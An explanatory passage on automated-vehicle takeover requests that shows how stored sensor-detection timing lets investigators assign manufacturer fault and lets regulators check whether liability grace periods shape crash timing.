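Even a complete record of who was in control doesn't show whether the car issued its takeover request too late. Suppose the car hits roadworks three seconds after the request. If its sensors had detected the cones 12 seconds before the crash, the software waited nine seconds too long. If a bend hid the cones until three seconds before the crash, the car was going too fast for the distance its sensors could cover. The manufacturer is responsible in both cases, but for different faults, and an investigator can tell them apart only if the car stores what its sensors detected and when.

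Regulators could use the same records to check whether liability rules affect design. They would compare the time between each takeover request and any crash that followed, before and after a new law took effect. If crashes began to cluster just after the end of the grace period, the most likely explanations would be that companies were timing requests to fit the law or that the period was too short for the drivers who needed it most.
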